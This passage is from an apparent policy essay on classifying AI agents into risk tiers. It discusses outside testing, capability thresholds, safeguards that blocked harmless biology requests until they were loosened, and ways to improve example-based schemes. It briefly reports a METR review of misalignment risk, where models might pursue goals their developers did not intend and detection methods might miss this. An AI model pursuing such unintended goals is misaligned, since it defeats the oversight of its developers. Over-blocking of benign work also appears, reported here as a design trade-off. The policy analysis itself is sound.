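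Outside testers have limits too. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had 10 business days of access to Opus 5.5 before its release and tested it on five tasks. The test concerned AI research and was not meant to verify any of Anthropic's thresholds. In October 2026, METR separately reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of goals their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, but it was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. That doubt applies to the threshold that depends on access, which matters most for agents, though it does not directly concern the biology results.

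Capability thresholds can also put agents in too high a tier. If ARC added the model's dangerous abilities as another dimension, the highest-dimension rule would put every product built on a CB-1 model in Tier 3, including a chatbot that recommends films. A company that ran all its agents on such a model would in effect label them all high-risk.

Safeguards on the model itself have a similar drawback. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned at the June launch that Fable's safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests, although they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic cut the biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still blocking work in areas such as virology and toxicology. Anthropic evidently came to think that most of the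 original blocks were unnecessary.

One way to limit this drawback is to base the model's safeguards on the capability threshold and the agent's tier on its permissions. The film chatbot could then stay in a low tier as long as its developer's safeguards remain in place. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 suggests the trade-off will continue, because Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for the more capable model and expected to keep blocking some benign uses.

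Small firms can't realistically run tests like the one for Mythos 5.2, which took 32 participants and a panel of graders. Anthropic's policy recommends that any future outside oversight try to spare smaller developers unnecessary work and suggests that one analysis could cover a broad category of models. A start-up that builds on a large company's model can reuse that company's results, but those results may no longer hold if the start-up retrains the model or removes its safeguards.

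Governments could do some of the testing. In December 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in Transformer, described three proposals in the US Congress that would each set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. None is law. Such evaluations would give small firms test results that don't depend on a developer's word, but each firm would still have to track the credentials it gives its own agents.

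### Cheaper repairs to schemes that use examples

A scheme could also keep its examples and choose them better. Neither Aiken nor Hanif and colleagues tested boundary cases, misuse examples, permission pairs or review dates, so the evidence for these repairs is indirect at best. Of the easy changes, rewording the levels has the most direct support, since Aiken found that descriptive labels made people's answers more consistent.

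Boundary cases show readers where one level ends and the next begins. In a good example from Zheng and colleagues, a market forecasting system that uses only a statistical model of past data is C1, but one that also weighs market sentiment and reasons about the company's internal knowledge is C2. In Allen's experiment with imaginary animals, similar past cases swayed people even when they had a rule. This gives some reason to expect boundary cases to help readers place AI systems in tiers, though that is still only a prediction. The same result suggests that a boundary case can also mislead readers about a similar system that belongs on the other side.

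The clearest gap in current agent schemes is the lack of misuse examples. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* describes a suitable case, in which Anthropic blocked scientists who had used Claude in ways that could support weapons development. Including it would remind assessors that dangerous users of a general-purpose product can look like ordinary professionals. But thinking about misuse led some practitioners in Schnitzer and colleagues' study to misclassify their systems, probably by placing them in too high a tier. Putting misuse examples beside a separate question about safeguards might prevent such errors, though this too is only a proposal.

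Pairs of examples that differ only in permissions are easy to write. IMDA already uses them, and Zheng and colleagues provide another by describing their data system at A2, where it would recommend repairs and leave humans to carry them out. The two versions have the same name, purpose and capability, so only the agent's permissions can explain the different ratings. Under the exemplar model, such pairs should help. Nobody has yet shown that they help people who assign risk tiers, but an experiment could test this by giving one group pairs and another group the same number of unrelated examples.

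Reclassifying agents on set dates has stronger indirect support, because there is good evidence that classifications go out of date. Anthropic's usage data shows that people let Claude Code act without approvals more often as they gain experience, and the FDA left metal-on-metal hip implants on the easier route for almost three decades. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also recommend reappraising each deployment regularly. None of this shows how many errors set dates would prevent.

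The right interval between reviews is hard to choose. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, Fable 5.1 on 1 September and Fable 5.2 on 9 November, so an agent updated with each release would have run on three models in five months. If a change happens at a random time, the next yearly review comes six months later on average. But very frequent reviews can be worse in quality. In 2024, Anthropic finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work.

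A new tool, credential or model could also trigger an immediate review, much as Canada's questionnaire must be updated when a system's functions or scope change. This works only if somebody reports the change, so a review on a fixed date gives the organisation another chance to find a credential that nobody reported.
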